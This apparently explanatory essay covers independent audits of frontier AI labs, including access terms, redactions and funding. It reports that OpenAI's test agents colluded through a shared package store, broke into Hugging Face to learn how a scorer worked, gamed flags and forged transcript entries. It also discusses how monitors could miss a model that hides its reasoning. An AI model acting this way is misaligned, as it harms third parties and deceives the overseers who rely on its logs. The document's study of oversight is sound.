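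METR (2026) reported in March that it had found new weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents, but none that severely undermined the main claims of the company's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR also studied what AI models could do without being caught inside OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, it concluded that models at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", for example to acquire more computing power. The two findings are compatible, because a company can argue that a risk is low without claiming that its monitoring has no gaps.

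A review is weaker evidence if the company can block its publication. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, but needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review. If companies approve only favourable reviews, readers won't see the unfavourable ones. New York's employers could similarly choose whether to post their hiring audits.

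### The Hugging Face inquiry

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) trace the attack to a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to exploit a known flaw in software and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but the agents found they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

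Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without exploiting anything. But they expected the automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject flags calculated this way, so they looked for ways to fool it. The researchers concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. As far as the researchers know, OpenAI had never turned on the transcript check.

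As an audit, the inquiry was narrow. OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July. The questions did not cover earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, OpenAI's investigation or its planned fixes. The researchers did not see OpenAI's own report before publication or check its claims. Outsiders can therefore learn a good deal from the inquiry about what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI responded well or could prevent a repeat. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI and called the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Even if only some of those allegations are right, the inquiry covered a small part of the problem.

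OpenAI originally planned for two days on site. It invited the researchers back for two more days after they questioned how it had put the data together, and for another two after they pointed out that the data was incomplete. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, though a small fraction of the relevant activity was still missing. OpenAI's willingness to share more data counts in its favour. But a two-day audit would have relied on poorer records, even if the company had hidden nothing.

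The agents had altered some of that evidence. They developed a way to make a transcript show a different command from the one an agent had run. About 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated contained such false entries, all of them small in scale as far as the researchers could tell. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. In the cases they saw, the aim was always to fool the automated scorer, never the humans. The agents seemed to have no interest in altering the record of their reasoning, so the researchers could compare it with the recorded commands.

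The researchers also couldn't read everything, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Greenblatt, who wrote in August that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

Missing records and careless readers affect some findings more than others. They can't easily create tens of thousands of messages about cheating, so the finding that the agents worked together is secure. The finding that false entries were small in scale is a negative one, so it depends on the readers noticing any large ones.

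### Redactions and goodwill

METR and Redwood took no payment from OpenAI for the inquiry, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models for their experiments. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the scope and terms. It let the researchers publish at most 30 extracts from the agents' raw reasoning, while their private report to the company had more than 100. In return, the researchers could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an explanation in the text, and they wrote that it had not.

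That statement lets readers distinguish a report with harmless gaps from one missing its main finding. But the researchers also admit they knew a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions. Still, an auditor who takes no money from a company can depend on its goodwill for access, much as Gujarat's pollution auditors depended on their clients for work.

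The terms were stricter for a pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring system, which METR and Redwood carried out between 21 July and 11 August and published in October. Each organisation sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI's staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the devices the researchers used had to stay there. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which the company could remove sensitive information. This time the researchers could not disclose the removals on their own authority. OpenAI told the researchers it had fixed the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

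### Embedded assessors

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Later that month, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes the accord as a commitment to independent evaluations, which is a weaker promise than employee-level access.

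Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced that a team from METR had started work. Its six members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds the design because the assessors may also work for other companies, though it says it will generally try to share those details where they really matter. Even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work.

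Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions in a few narrow categories, and METR can publicly dispute those redactions without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic plans three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest, such as SecureBio, do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier will see more and can publish on much the same terms as METR.

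OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The agreement with Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, has the most detailed public terms. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Transluce will examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse the internals of models during training.

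| Assessor | Company | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, privileged material or model design |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Chemical and biological risks | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models subvert their developers' controls | Four months; OpenAI chooses which staff it may interview |
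| METR | OpenAI | Bad behaviour in training | One training run |
| Transluce | OpenAI | OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Model internals during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR has preliminarily agreed with OpenAI on a second, broader study of its monitoring, and Transluce hopes to return for about eight weeks in early 2027. As the blogger thezvi points out, Goodfire is closer to a contractor than an auditor, since its findings are mainly for the people who build the models.

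### Apollo's four claims

Apollo wants to know whether models attempt to subvert the methods that developers use to align and control them or their successors. Nobody can show directly that a model would never do this. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) therefore divides the negative into four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence:

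1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests do not bring it out.
3. The model never attempted it during internal use.
4. The developer would detect the reasoning behind it.

Six people from Apollo will assess these claims at OpenAI over four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will have access to training data, the rewards models received, written reasoning where available, and model copies saved at different stages of training, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

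An assessor can search the reward records for cases where a model earned a high score by undermining a control. But training could also reward behaviour that only resembles subversion. Earlier joint work by Apollo and OpenAI found that during reinforcement learning, models can increasingly favour satisfying the grader over doing what users ask. A model that learns to satisfy a grader may later learn to deceive one, even if no single reward was for deception.

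The claim about tests has the same limits as any clean test record, especially if the model can recognise a test. Internal use is different because it has already happened, so somebody could in principle check every session, but there are far too many to read. The company relies on automated monitors instead, and an assessor who finds no reported attempts needs to know how many the monitors would have missed. The false entries in the Hugging Face transcripts show that the logs need protection too. A clean record for one model is also weak evidence about the next model, or about what outside users might provoke the same model to do after release.

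An assessor could test the claim about detection by planting subversive behaviour in a copy of the model and checking whether the monitors detect it. The Hugging Face agents give some reason to expect that they would, because the agents wrote openly about how to fake their transcripts. However, one of them speculated that "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged", so it may have been candid partly because it didn't expect anyone to read its reasoning. Monitors that work on such agents could fail on a model that had learned to leave its plans out of its written reasoning.

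Much of the other evidence depends on this last claim. Suppose the reviews of training, tests and internal use each miss a subversive model 20% of the time. If their failures were independent, all three would miss it only 0.8% of the time. But if half of each review's failures happen because the model conceals its reasoning, which defeats all three at once, they would all miss it about 10% of the time. Treating the checks as independent makes them look much more reliable than they are, as with the three versions of a program that shared the same bugs.

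The four claims also concern only what a model does to its developer, and they wouldn't reveal that the developer had broken its own safety rules. Checking for such violations is an evaluator's main job, according to thezvi, who objects that none of OpenAI's four agreements covers it.

### How much access is enough?

Critics of OpenAI's programme mostly compare it with what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She values conversations with staff because "They tell you what you're missing". If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo's assessors must inform OpenAI before having a substantive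 conversation, which might well deter employees with serious complaints about the company.

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from staff unless it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but it can't redact something simply because a finding is unfavourable. These terms should prevent OpenAI from blocking a finding without readers knowing, though readers may learn only that something is missing.

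OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers closely involved with the Hugging Face inquiry. According to thezvi, the stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately while working with outsiders. He takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified but thinks they could discourage other staff from speaking to assessors. All three researchers see the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says he had watched auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asked his colleagues why they were negotiating at all, given what Altman had already promised.

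OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It adds that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. Mother Jones notes that OpenAI itself describes METR's scope as narrower than METR proposed in October.

The lack of standards is a good reason to start with pilots, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI offers so much less than Anthropic, which has no standards to follow either. The two companies' positions on outside review used to be closer. Reuters reported in October that both had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

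Security is a stronger reason for caution. Both companies worry that assessors could reveal trade secrets, and the same few organisations work for several rivals. Assessors are also targets for attackers. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. These risks mainly justify controls on what assessors can take away, such as company laptops and a separate team. They are a weaker reason for a list of approved interviewees, because an assessor who already works on site with confidential training data is not obviously a greater risk after talking to another engineer.

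### Who pays the assessors

METR relies on donations and takes no funding from AI companies. Its donors include individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. In the six months to August 2026, it raised about $71 million in commitments.

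Other assessors depend on the companies they assess. In September Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. That averages at least $200 million a year each, far more than METR is likely to raise from donors.

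Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate, and it is hard to see how a firm paid on this scale could fully meet them. Anthropic acknowledges the problem. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that the company would prefer pooled or government funding, but neither has a settled system.

With pooled funding, AI companies would pay into a common fund that paid the assessors, so no single company could threaten to withhold a fee. But if each company still chose its own assessor, assessors would have a reason to be lenient to get the next assignment. The Gujarat experiment took both the payment and the choice away from the plants, so it is not evidence that a central fund alone would work. An industry that paid for the whole fund could also cut the fund's budget if the reports became embarrassing.

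Government funding would remove that threat and could come with legal powers. Anthropic compares embedded assessors to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but admits the parallel isn't perfect. The largest difference is that a bank can't refuse its examiners, whereas METR works at Anthropic by invitation. Some critics of private auditors point to conflicts of interest in accounting and think only state regulation is adequate. But a public body would need to recruit people who can examine frontier models, and it would be vulnerable to budget cuts and political pressure.

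Brundage and colleagues suggest safeguards that would help under any of these arrangements. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry. Companies, donors, investors and insurers would also fund independent checks of audit quality. These measures are more modest than a new funding system, but legislators could add them to audit requirements that let companies choose their auditors. Illinois will have such a requirement from January 2028, when frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must commission independent audits and publish summaries.
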